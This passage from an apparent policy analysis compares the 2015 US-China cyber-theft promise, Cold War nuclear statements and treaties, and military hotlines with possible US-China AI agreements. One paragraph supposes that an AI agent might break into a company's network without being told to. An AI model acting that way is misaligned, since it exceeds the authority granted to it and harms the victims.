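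A total of 262 compromises over 40 months is fewer than seven new ones a month, so a month with more than 70 active compromises must have included many that had lasted for some time. Companies often discover such intrusions long after they begin. The national security blog emptywheel (2016) pointed out that FireEye's recent figures might rise as more victims asked it to investigate. The count for May 2016 is especially doubtful because FireEye published it within weeks. Late discovery is a weaker explanation for the fall in late 2014, because victims had had well over a year to discover intrusions from that period.

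The counts also combine the commercial theft that Xi promised to stop with spying on governments and armed forces, and FireEye did not show how much of the decline was in each. It admitted that it often could not tell the two apart without knowing who eventually used the data. In one case, a group collected an American technology company's files on navigation software, which could have helped either a Chinese competitor or the Chinese navy.

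FireEye still saw 13 groups break into company networks in the US, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In several cases it saw no evidence that they took data. A senior American official told Reuters in June 2016 that the US government was not yet ready to say China was fully complying.

Hacking began to fall before the promise, so the promise cannot have caused the fall, but it may have helped the fall last. Hacking could have recovered once Xi had returned from Washington, but FireEye's figures show no recovery for at least eight months. The negotiations could also have reduced hacking somewhat before the two presidents announced their result. The data cannot separate these effects from the effect of the threat of sanctions, which was strongest at the same time.

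### Reform, redirection or concealment

Xi's reorganisation of China's state hackers may also explain the decline. He had been centralising control over cyber operations since taking power, and his campaign against corruption made it riskier for officers to use state equipment for private jobs. Mike Oppenheim, a senior manager at FireEye, told FCW that the reorganisation might have contributed to an "administrative lull". This fits the gradual start of the decline, but Xi created the new military branch for cyber operations only on 31 December 2015, after most of the fall, so if the reorganisation was the cause, its earlier and less visible steps must have been responsible.

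FireEye partly credited public exposure and American pressure for the decline. It had an interest in that conclusion, since its subsidiary had written the most famous exposé. Still, the decline started soon after the indictments, which gives its explanation some support.

Segal and Laskai suggest that China may never have intended to give up commercial theft. It was already moving the work from PLA hackers, who were easy to notice, to more skilled hackers at the Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence agency. On this view, Xi accepted diplomatic credit for a lull that would have happened anyway, and the theft continued in forms that American companies were less likely to detect.

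Concealment probably does not fully explain the decline in Chinese spying seen in the US. Fortune reported that as it declined there, security companies saw more Chinese spying on Russia, Japan, South Korea and other places. A researcher at the Russian company Kaspersky Lab said one group appeared to stop attacking American energy companies and turn to Russian diplomats. If Chinese hackers had simply become harder to detect, researchers would probably not have noticed them more often elsewhere. Some of the hackers seem to have received new targets, though the new work was mostly political and military spying, which the promise did not cover.

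### How the promise broke down

The Trump administration reaffirmed the promise at a meeting with Chinese officials in October 2017. The following month the Justice Department charged three Chinese employees of the security company Boyusec with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble for commercial gain.

In March 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) reported that cyber theft had become a preferred Chinese method of collecting commercial information, partly because of its "plausible deniability". It also found that China had violated the 2015 promise. In a memorandum that month (Federal Register, 2018), Trump said that China "conducts and supports" theft from American companies' networks, and he ordered action on tariffs.

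American agencies did not all agree on whether China was keeping the promise. In July the State Department would say only that it was "monitoring" the matter (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). The trade office had a reason to find a violation, because it was building a legal case for tariffs. There were no inspectors and no agreed way to judge a complaint, so each agency could reach the conclusion that suited its work.

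In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement and that its behaviour had worsened over the previous year, according to Bloomberg's *China Violating Cyber Agreement With U.S., NSA Official Says*. But he also said that the number of attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015, as the South China Morning Post reported. Joyce had access to intelligence that private companies lacked, and his account suggests that the promise held reasonably well for about two years.

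Segal and Laskai's other explanation is that hacking returned because the bargain stopped being worthwhile for China. Trump was restricting Chinese investment and imposing tariffs, so China had less goodwill to protect and less reason to think that good behaviour would spare it punishment. If China only ever meant to hide its hacking, as their first explanation holds, the US needed better detection from the start. But if China stopped complying because relations collapsed, the threat of sanctions worked only while the US was also willing to withhold them.

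The promise did have one lasting result, which was that China publicly accepted a rule against commercial cyber theft. Before 2015 it had dismissed the American distinction between commercial and political spying as hypocritical. After the promise, it made similar ones to Britain, Canada and Australia, and accepted the same rule in a G20 statement. Joyce could therefore accuse China of breaking a rule it had accepted, though the rule did not stop the theft from returning.

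### What AI shares with each case

The two cases differ in most of the ways that matter for AI.

| | Climate, 2014 | Cyber theft, 2015 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reasons to comply | Strong in China, which wanted cleaner air and new energy industries | Weak, since theft helped Chinese companies | Strong for preventing accidents and terrorism, weak for slowing down |
| Visibility of violations | Good, though slow | Partial, and the purpose is often unclear | Good for released models, poor for secret training or military use |
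| Threatened penalties | None | Indictments and sanctions | None tied to the 2026 statements |
| Change of leaders | The US left twice, but China continued | The promise broke down under Trump | Not yet tested |

AI resembles climate when a country needs to take precautions for its own safety. Whatever the US does, China does not want terrorists to use its models to make a pathogen, just as it wanted to clean up the air in Beijing. The 2014 method would be easy to copy for such risks. Each government could choose its own safety measures and let the other examine them in private, and then both could announce their measures on the same day, with target dates. This would add to Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" by giving each president a published commitment to defend.

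Climate is a weaker comparison for limits on AI capability. A country that exceeds its emissions target by a few percent gains no decisive advantage over its rival, and other governments have years to respond. A country that secretly trains a much stronger model might gain a large advantage within months. Emissions also leave evidence in fuel statistics and the atmosphere, while much of the evidence of a training run stays inside a data centre.

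A promise not to use AI agents against the other country's companies would be much closer to the cyber case. The victims could discover violations on their own networks, and security companies could publish what they found without either government's permission. Disputes over who was responsible would be harder to settle than they were with human hackers, since an agent may break into a network without being told to. A government could then truthfully say that it had not "knowingly" supported the attack. A useful promise would therefore have to cover both what a government orders and what it does after it learns of such an incident.

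Secret training and military use lack even this kind of check, because neither requires breaking into anyone's network. Mandiant could expose the PLA because it worked for the companies the PLA had stolen from. If a laboratory passed an agreed limit, there would be no equivalent group of victims to notice.

Penalties would also be harder to arrange than in 2015, when Obama had a punishment ready and could hold it back if the hacking stopped. The US has already imposed its main restriction on Chinese AI, the export controls on chips. It did so for reasons of competition and security, and it has not offered to lift the controls in return for restraint. It could threaten to tighten them, but China may reasonably expect that to happen whatever it does. China could threaten to restrict rare earths, which the US would take seriously. Either threat would bring trade disputes further into a dialogue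 that the two countries' trade negotiators already run.

In 2015, the US was asking China to stop a practice that the US said it did not engage in itself. A limit on frontier AI would require more of the US, which has the lead, than of China. American negotiators could not rely only on pressuring China, because they would also have to persuade their own president to give something up.

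## From the Geneva statement of 1985 to the cuts of 1991

American and Soviet leaders gave up thousands of nuclear weapons at the end of the Cold War, some under a treaty and some through voluntary pledges. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in Geneva in November 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and two years later they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each went on television to announce cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, which their governments carried out without a treaty.

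### A sentence written overnight

The sentence was Reagan's, and he had first used it to argue for more weapons. In a radio address in April 1982 (Reagan Library, 1982), he told Americans who feared nuclear war that he was with them, but he rejected a freeze on nuclear arsenals and said the United States had to build up its forces to match the Soviet Union's. Michael Krepon, a veteran of arms control, writes in *The Canonical Affirmation* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) that the line "didn't change anything" when Reagan repeated it to the Japanese parliament in 1983. Soviet leaders were more worried at the time by a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons.

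Neither government expected much from Geneva, and they had not drafted a final statement, according to the National Security Archive's *To the Geneva Summit* (2005). Gorbachev mainly wanted Reagan to abandon the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned missile defence based partly in space, but Reagan refused. On the last evening Gorbachev told his staff to resolve the remaining differences, and two officials, Rozanne Ridgway and Aleksandr Bessmertnykh, negotiated the text until about six in the morning, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

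An American negotiator's papers, in the Reagan Library's *Geneva Summit Records* (2026), include a typed draft in which the two sides agreed that nuclear war was "inadmissible", that no one could win it and that no one must ever unleash it. Handwritten changes bring this close to Reagan's sentence. The typed wording was probably Soviet, since the Soviet parliament used very similar words when it endorsed the statement, according to a translation held by DTIC, the Pentagon's technical archive. Each side therefore arrived with its own wording of a view it already held, much as Biden and Xi seem to have done before their 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

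Missiles were harder to agree on. According to the same papers, Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, asked the Soviets to accept a sentence promising a separate agreement on land-based intermediate-range missiles. They refused, and Bessmertnykh objected that it ignored British and French missiles. By morning they had accepted vaguer wording. In the final text, also published by the Reagan Library (1985), the two sides called for early progress on "the idea of an interim INF agreement" and said they would agree on ways to verify compliance. These clauses were probably more useful to the negotiators than the famous sentence.

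### From Geneva to the INF Treaty

The talks that led to the treaty had begun four years earlier, in October 1981. NATO had decided in 1979 to put new American missiles in Western Europe in response to new Soviet ones, while offering to negotiate limits on both. Soon after the talks began, Reagan proposed that neither side should have any such missiles. The Soviets walked out in November 1983, when the American missiles began to arrive. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, the two foreign ministers agreed in January 1985 to resume the talks. That was ten months before Geneva and two months before Gorbachev came to power.

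Three Soviet positions still stood in the way of an INF agreement. The Soviet Union wanted to count British and French missiles, was reluctant to let foreign inspectors onto its territory, and would not sign unless the US limited SDI.

The Soviet Union made its first concession on inspection. At a conference in Stockholm in September 1986, it agreed with 34 other countries that each could send inspectors to check the others' large military exercises, and that the host country could not refuse. Reagan and Gorbachev had called for the early completion of that conference in their 1985 Geneva statement.

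They met again in Reykjavik the following month and settled most of an INF deal. Neither side would keep intermediate-range missiles in Europe, and each could keep 100 warheads on such missiles elsewhere. Gorbachev stopped insisting that the deal count British and French missiles, and he accepted inspections in principle. But he offered all this, along with deep cuts in long-range weapons, only if Reagan would confine SDI to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and they signed nothing.

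Gorbachev gave up the last condition on 28 February 1987, when he announced that the Soviet Union would sign an INF agreement without a limit on SDI. The physicist Andrei Sakharov had publicly urged him to do so that month, arguing that the defence would never work well enough to justify holding up the cuts. That summer the two sides extended the ban to shorter-range missiles and to the whole world. This made cheating easier to detect, because finding one banned missile would now prove a violation.

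The Americans became more cautious once the Soviets had agreed to inspections. In August 1987 Washington dropped its demand for the right to inspect any suspicious site, partly because its intelligence agencies and defence contractors did not want Soviet inspectors in their buildings. American AI companies might well react the same way to Chinese inspectors. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5.

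### Whether the sentence caused anything

Twenty years after the Geneva summit, Gorbachev wrote in an article for the Arms Control Association that a real effort to reduce nuclear weapons was the "inescapable logical consequence" of the statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The European Leadership Network's *A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought* says the statement "paved the way" for arms control treaties. In Washington in December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev issued another joint statement, reproduced by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. In it, they said that the Geneva and Reykjavik meetings had "laid the basis for concrete steps".

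Reagan had already believed the sentence in 1982, but he concluded from it that the way to avoid a nuclear war was to have enough weapons to deter one. Believing it therefore did not commit him to arms cuts, and a reader who knew only the sentence could not have told whether he meant to build missiles or destroy them.

Causes that did not depend on the Geneva statement explain the Soviet concessions better. The Soviet economy was in trouble, and in a September 1985 assessment, American intelligence analysts expected Gorbachev to be willing to spend less on defence, according to the National Security Archive. He had also replaced his foreign minister of 28 years with Eduard Shevardnadze, who shared his views. The treaty also benefited the Soviet military by removing American Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could reach parts of the Soviet Union within minutes.

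The Geneva statement may have helped Gorbachev at home. When he returned, he repeatedly stressed its anti-war language and played down the quarrel over SDI. The parliament's endorsement also gave officials who favoured cuts something to quote to those who did not. The meeting itself probably mattered more, because each leader learned that the other was not bluffing about SDI. Reagan really thought it could prevent nuclear war, and Gorbachev really feared weapons in space. Even so, Gorbachev took another 15 months to drop his condition.

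The sentence seems mostly to have recorded a change already under way. Krepon says that sceptics noticed when the two leaders said it together, but were convinced when they saw the leaders act on it. Reagan and Gorbachev would very probably still have signed the treaty if the negotiators had failed to agree on the sentence that night, but they would not have signed it if Gorbachev had kept his condition about SDI.

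### Missiles destroyed in front of inspectors

The treaty banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles, nuclear and conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by the deadline of 1 June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The Soviet Union, which had made most of the concessions, destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice as many as the US, which destroyed 846.

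Soviet inspectors watched the first American missile destroyed at an ammunition plant in Texas on 8 September 1988, and American inspectors watched the last Soviet ones destroyed in May 1991, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* counts five types of on-site inspection. Inspectors did the following:

- checked each side's declared numbers at the start
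- watched the destruction of missiles
- confirmed that bases had closed
- visited declared sites at short notice
- kept a permanent watch at the gates of one missile factory in each country

The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, made a permitted long-range missile that closely resembled a banned one.

Even these inspections did not account for warheads. The countries had to destroy the missiles but could keep the warheads for other weapons, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. Counting warheads would have required far more intrusive checks, because they are small and their designs are secret.

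The treaty also needed regular maintenance. A joint commission met 26 times in its first 13 years and amended the inspection arrangements 16 times, according to the U.S. State Department. Both powers had kept missiles in allied countries, which had to consent to inspections on their soil. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* describes how West Germany promised, outside the treaty, to destroy its own Pershing IA missiles and did so without INF inspections. That political commitment removed one of the last obstacles to a binding agreement.

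The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban had no end date. In July 2014 the US first publicly accused Russia of violating it with a new land-based cruise missile. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own. It said the missile's range fell just short of 500 kilometres, and American inspectors no longer had the right to check. Donald Trump also complained that China had never joined the treaty and had built large numbers of missiles of the banned types. The US gave six months' notice and left on 2 August 2019.

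Vladimir Putin then promised that Russia would not be the first to deploy such missiles. NATO dismissed the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed some. In August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer felt bound by the promise. It had lasted six years, compared with 31 for the treaty, though the comparison is not entirely fair because Putin made the promise after relations had already broken down.

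### The sentence returns

Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin repeated Reagan's sentence in Geneva in June 2021, and Putin and Xi Jinping repeated it later that month. France and Britain resisted until 3 January 2022, when they joined the US, Russia and China in a joint statement that included the sentence. A commentary from the European Leadership Network had called their resistance an anachronism, though it also described the sentence as "trivial" if taken literally.

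Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. Three days into the war, Putin publicly ordered his nuclear forces onto higher alert, apparently to deter Western countries from intervening.

No outsider could prove that Putin broke the promise. A leader can believe that no one should fight a nuclear war and still threaten one, because a threat works by making the other side afraid of that war. The January 2022 statement also expressed a wish to avoid military confrontations, but it set no rule about threats or alerts. No one has used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, and in November 2022 Xi publicly opposed both the use of nuclear weapons and threats to use them. The shared statement may have made that easier for Xi to say, but China also had its own strong reasons to fear a nuclear war between its closest partner and NATO.

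Xi's call in Shenzhen to keep AI under human control has the same weakness, since it too states an aim without setting a rule.

### Cuts without a treaty

In 1991 both powers still had thousands of tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range weapons meant for use on or near a battlefield. The INF Treaty had not covered most of them. On 27 September, Bush announced that the US would destroy some and withdraw others, whatever the Soviet Union did, and he suggested what it might do in return. Gorbachev replied with Soviet pledges on 5 October, and Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, confirmed and extended them on 29 January 1992. The three announcements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

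| Tactical weapons | Bush | Gorbachev | Yeltsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all, including about 1,300 shells and 850 warheads for Lance missiles | Destroy all, and nuclear mines as well | Confirmed |
| Weapons at sea | Remove from surface ships and attack submarines, and destroy many | Remove from the same types of vessel, and destroy some | Destroy a third |
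| Warheads for air defence missiles | No pledge | Move to central stores, and destroy some | Destroy half |
| Weapons for short-range aircraft | No pledge | Store them if the US did the same | Destroy half |

Bush and Gorbachev also took their long-range bombers and hundreds of long-range missiles off alert. Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to nuclear tests. He was setting up a committee with Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to carry out his pledges, according to a document from the papers of his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev. He could no longer assume that the republics would follow an order from Moscow.

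Eli Corin, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, says the initiatives led the two countries to withdraw perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service, the deepest nuclear reductions up to that time. The National Security Archive (2016) describes the result as "real disarmament at lightning speed". Corin cites estimates by Joshua Handler of Princeton University that the American tactical arsenal fell from 7,165 weapons in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001. Handler put the Russian arsenal at 3,590 in 2001, down from between 15,000 and 21,700. By the summer of 1992 the US had removed all its tactical weapons from South Korea and all but a few hundred bombs from Europe.

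### Why Bush did not seek a treaty

Bush was afraid that the Soviet Union would lose control of its weapons. Corin writes that when hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, American intelligence noticed "anomalies" in the Soviet missile forces. Washington was unsure who controlled the arsenal and expected the country to break up. It worried especially about tactical weapons because they were small, numerous and easier to steal. In early September Bush asked his advisers for new proposals, and he announced the result three weeks later.

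A treaty would have taken too long to negotiate. The INF Treaty had taken six years from the first talks to signature, and START, the treaty on long-range weapons that Bush and Gorbachev had signed that July, had taken nine. The Soviet Union ceased to exist less than three months after Gorbachev's reply, so American negotiators would have lost the other party partway through the talks. By the spring of 1992, Russia had brought home all the tactical weapons outside its borders. The danger was smaller than Bush had feared, because the Soviet military shared his concern and had begun withdrawing weapons from most of the republics before the coup.

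Verification would also have been very difficult. INF inspectors could count large missiles and watch them being destroyed, but the same gun can fire a nuclear or a conventional shell. Inspectors would therefore have had to examine individual warheads, in storage and aboard warships, without learning how they worked, and neither navy wanted that. By making promises instead of negotiating a treaty, the two presidents avoided a problem that might have delayed the cuts for years.

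### What the lack of verification cost

Nobody outside Russia knows how fully it kept its promises. Handler's estimate of the 1991 Soviet arsenal is uncertain by 6,700 weapons, almost as many as the whole American tactical arsenal held that year. Even the American figures do not quite match. Bush had pledged to destroy all 850 Lance warheads, but official documents later showed that the US had dismantled 1,170.

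Russia said in 2000 that it had "fully and consistently implemented" its initiatives. When an American official questioned this in 2004, the Russian foreign ministry replied that the initiatives were gestures of goodwill, not obligations. Since 2020 the State Department has said that Russia is not keeping all its pledges, which Russia denies. The two sides have no commission to hear the dispute and no right to inspect each other's storage sites.

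American officials have cited their doubts about the Russian count as a reason to develop new weapons, and in its 2018 nuclear review the first Trump administration proposed a new nuclear cruise missile for ships and submarines. Bush had put an earlier missile of this kind into storage in 1991. In 2023 Putin announced that Russia had moved tactical weapons into Belarus. This partly reversed the withdrawal of 1992, and he did not have to give notice or leave a treaty to do it.

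Two American presidents tried to replace the promises with firmer commitments. In 1997 Bill Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that a future START III treaty should deal with tactical weapons, but consultations ended in 2000 without a result. Barack Obama sought talks on these weapons after 2010, but Russia declined. Once both sides had made the easy cuts, Russia had little reason to negotiate over the remaining weapons, because it had more of them than the US and now relied on them to make up for its weaker conventional forces.

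When George W. Bush proposed in 2001 that the United States and Russia cut their long-range weapons without a formal agreement, Russia, which was then the more anxious side, insisted on a treaty. They signed one in Moscow in 2002. It was very short and had no verification provisions of its own, so it legally bound the United States but gave Russia no new way to check American compliance.

### When a promise was enough

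In 1985 the two leaders announced a shared belief, but reductions came only after their officials had negotiated a treaty with inspections. In 1991 the two countries announced cuts and made them without first negotiating a treaty. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* argues that this proved negotiation was "not the only way to cut nuclear arsenals". That is true, but 1991 was an unusually favourable case.

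Both countries wanted most of the cuts anyway. Colin Powell, the most senior American military officer, had asked for a study of tactical weapons. It recommended scrapping nuclear artillery, which was expensive and troublesome to maintain and had lost much of its purpose as conventional weapons became more accurate. The Warsaw Pact had also dissolved, so short-range weapons in Germany were aimed at newly friendly countries. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian arms control expert and member of parliament, said in 1999 that the Russian weapons would have become obsolete and been dismantled in any case.

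This limits what the initiatives can show about promises, but they were not empty. The Pentagon's civilian policy staff had opposed even the cut in nuclear artillery, and Bush went further than Powell's study had. Gorbachev had been proposing similar measures for years. In a November 1991 report, reproduced by the Center for History and New Media, the CIA expected his pledges to lead to the destruction of almost 75 percent of Soviet tactical warheads if he carried them out, but it doubted that he could. Arbatov may be right that Russia would have retired the weapons eventually, but the timing mattered a great deal because the Soviet Union was collapsing.

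Bush also acted on his announcement almost at once. He could order the Army to bring its shells home without asking the Senate, and allied governments, ships' crews and local people could see some of the weapons being removed. The cuts were only moderately convincing as a signal, because Bush was giving up weapons his generals no longer valued. Gorbachev still learned much more from them than he would have from another joint statement. He could also cite them to his own military, which would have found it harder to accept cuts that the Americans were not making.

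Most importantly, neither side could gain much by cheating. Bush still had thousands of long-range weapons to deter an attack, so a few thousand hidden Soviet artillery shells would not have left the US defenseless. He worried mainly that Gorbachev would be unable to control the Soviet weapons, so he was better off making it easy for Gorbachev to withdraw them, even if the US could not count how many were withdrawn.

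Some AI risks resemble those behind the 1991 cuts. If American officials feared that a Chinese laboratory would lose control of a dangerous model or let criminals steal it, they would want China to secure the model even if they could not inspect the work. An American president could tighten security around American models first and invite Xi to do the same. Trump commands the country's nuclear forces, as Bush did, so he could also order the Pentagon to keep AI out of the systems that launch nuclear weapons, publish the order and ask China to match it.

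He does not command Anthropic or OpenAI in the same way, and AI companies do not regard their frontier models as obsolete. A limit on training such models would therefore be much harder to secure by promises alone. It would also be easier to reverse, because replacing a dismantled nuclear warhead takes a factory and a good deal of time, while a company can start running a shelved model again the same day.

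## Crisis channels between rivals: hotlines and rules for incidents

Rivals can set up a hotline more easily than they can cut weapons, because neither has to give anything up. Trump and Xi agreed to open an AI incident channel, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the trade site ChinaTechNews, compared it to a nuclear hotline. The US has had crisis lines with both Moscow and Beijing, and they have worked very differently.

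### The hotline of 1963

The US proposed a direct line to Moscow in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. The two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963, and it took effect the same day. The US government printed it in its official treaty series, as the State Department's *Direct communications link, memorandum of understanding, with annex* (1963), which suggests that Washington considered it binding despite its modest title. The text, which appears in FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), required each government to keep its end of the line working and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but neither duty obliged the leader to reply.

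The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow used teleprinters rather than telephones, which gave leaders time to read and think before they answered. *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, a State Department history, describes a telegraph cable that ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. The two countries agreed in 1971 to add satellite circuits and in 1984 to add fax machines, which could send maps.

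During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the US used the hotline to prevent the Soviets from misunderstanding its fleet movements in the Mediterranean, and it used the hotline again in the 1973 war. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, say the two powers used it dozens of times in all. No one can know whether any of these crises would have ended worse without it, but both governments thought it useful enough to pay for modernising it three times.

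American negotiators argued in 1962 that it was unnecessary to list in advance when a leader might use the line. That made sense for this kind of line, since a leader who urgently wants to explain himself does not need a rule requiring it.

### Rules for ships and aircraft

American and Soviet warships often bumped each other in the 1960s, and aircraft from both sides staged mock attacks. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying close to the USS Essex several times, killing its whole crew, according to Pedrozo (2012) in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. The US had proposed talks that spring, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. Naval staffs needed only two sessions of nine days each to reach an agreement, according to Smith in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. John Warner, the US Navy secretary, and Sergei Gorshkov, the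 Soviet Admiral of the Fleet, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972, during Richard Nixon's summit in Moscow.

The agreement requires ships to stay clear of the other side's formations, and spying ships must keep far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews may not stage mock attacks, shine lights at the other side's bridges or perform aerobatics over its ships. They must use agreed signals when manoeuvring close together, and each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything dangerous to shipping or aircraft, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviets also wanted fixed minimum distances, but the US Navy refused, and the issue was still open 45 years later, according to a Naval War College historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute.

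Complaints go through the naval attachés in each capital, and delegations led by naval officers meet every year to review them. The first review, in 1973, led the two sides to also ban mock attacks on merchant ships. The reviews were secret, which allowed some candour. According to a second article for the U.S. Naval Institute, an American diplomat who attended two of them in the 1980s saw a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promise to punish him.

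This system also worked between meetings. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, its navy harassed the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The US protested under the agreement and the harassment stopped, according to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016).

### How far incidents fell

The most quoted figure is that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. Pedrozo took it from an article by a retired American admiral, and the fall may be partly due to other causes. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) reports that incidents had already dropped sharply from late 1968 through 1969, without any agreement, and then risen again in 1970. A comparison that starts from a bad year will exaggerate the agreement's effect. Relations between the two countries were also improving at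 the time.

The definition of an incident is also unclear. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of a book by Winkler, says he lists over 300 reportable incidents since 1972 involving the US and either the Soviet (later Russian) or the Chinese navy. At 40 a year, incidents with the Soviet navy alone would have passed 300 within eight years. Either incidents became much rarer later or the two counts use different definitions.

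Other evidence does suggest a real improvement. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 war without a serious incident. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

The worst later clash came in February 1988, when two Soviet warships rammed two American ones in the Black Sea. The American ships were sailing through waters the Soviet Union claimed, to assert a right of passage. The navies had rules for meeting on the high seas, but their governments disagreed about whether the American ships could be in these waters at all. China and the US have the same kind of disagreement across a much larger area.

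### The lines between Washington and Beijing

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed an agreement to consult each other regularly on safety at sea. It provided for annual meetings like those with the Soviets, but had no detailed rules or signals. The Americans had kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the title because the phrase evoked the Cold War. That April the two governments announced a secure telephone line between their presidents, and in 2008 they agreed on one between their defence ministries.

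The United States and China added rules in 2014, in two non-binding memoranda. One covered notice of major military activities. The other covered encounters at sea and warned against aiming guns or targeting radar at the other side. A 2015 annex extended the second memorandum to aircraft. Crews were to follow its rules "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements", as quoted in The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015). A pilot whose mission was to drive the other aircraft away could easily claim that exception.

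Freeman and McFarland describe what happened when the US tried to talk to China in a crisis:

| Year | Crisis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake | Jiang Zemin refused Bill Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | A Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided | China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
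| 2016 | A Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledged radio messages and then ignored them |
| 2020 | China feared an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley reassured his Chinese counterpart by telephone |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan | The US defence secretary and Milley could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The US shot down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refused the call |

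The 2001 collision killed the Chinese pilot, and the American crew made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held them for 11 days. Military contacts stopped for more than a year, although the two sides held a special meeting in Guam that September, under the consultation agreement, to discuss the collision. In 2022 China suspended several military dialogues after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, closing routine channels just when they might have been useful.

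Within hours of the 2023 Chinese balloon incident, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, called China on a crisis hotline, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). China refused to talk, saying the US had not created the "proper atmosphere". Under the 2008 arrangement, one capital requests a call and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, according to a report on the Nepali site Setopati. China's refusal was unhelpful, but it probably didn't break the arrangement's rules.

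Some missed calls may have had more mundane causes. In May 2021 Pentagon officials said China's top military officer had ignored three attempts to reach him. The Chinese newspaper Global Times replied, according to The San Juan Daily Star, that China had offered US defence secretary Lloyd Austin a conversation with its defence minister instead. The two sides apparently had not agreed on who Austin's counterpart was.

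China often negotiates new channels after a crisis that the old ones did little to calm. It agreed to the presidential line after a confrontation over Taiwan in 1996, and to the two memoranda in the year the US indicted Chinese military hackers. Freeman and McFarland conclude that China values the negotiations mainly for repairing relations. If so, its agreement to an AI incident channel in September is weak evidence that it would use one.

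### "Seatbelts for speeders"

Chinese officials are reluctant partly because safety rules may encourage the behaviour that China wants to stop. American ships and aircraft regularly gather intelligence within 200 nautical miles of the Chinese coast, which China calls illegal and threatening. If a hotline makes an accident less likely to turn into a war, the US has less reason to stay away. RSIS (2023), a Singapore school of international studies, notes that taking a call in a crisis can also look like giving in.

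The US replies that the waters and airspace are international and that it will operate there anyway. In 2014 a senior Chinese general demanded an end to "close-in" surveillance, and the head of the US Navy answered, "we'll proceed ahead," according to The Diplomat's *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014).

The Chinese objection is logical, since danger can put pressure on the US only while it lasts. One Chinese officer told American counterparts that China cared about its people's safety but cared more about national security. But the pressure has achieved little. The US resumed surveillance flights the month after the 2001 collision, in which the only person killed was Chinese. Better rules would probably have made American flights safer for both sides without changing their number much.

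China's political system also makes it hard to answer quickly. Junior officers risk accusations of foreign influence if they speak to Americans, so nobody wants to pick up the phone until the leadership has decided on a response, which can take days.

### Why the Soviet arrangements lasted

Legal form made some difference. In the spring of 1980, months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Soviet ships and aircraft harassed an American ship in the Barents Sea, and US Navy leaders considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon legal adviser warned that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach and demand a new negotiation (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). The Americans went to Moscow two weeks later. The adviser would have had a weaker argument if the agreement had been a non-binding memorandum. But even with a binding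 agreement, the US put off the 1985 review by about six months after the killing of an American officer in East Germany.

The 1998 agreement with China is evidence against attributing too much to legal form. Washington published it in the same treaty series as the Soviet agreements, but it did not keep the two militaries talking. The second Naval Institute article suggests that it had too little authority in Beijing because only the defence ministries had signed it, whereas Warner and Gorshkov signed for their governments. That may be part of the explanation, but high rank did not guarantee contact either, since Jiang refused a call from the American president in 1999.

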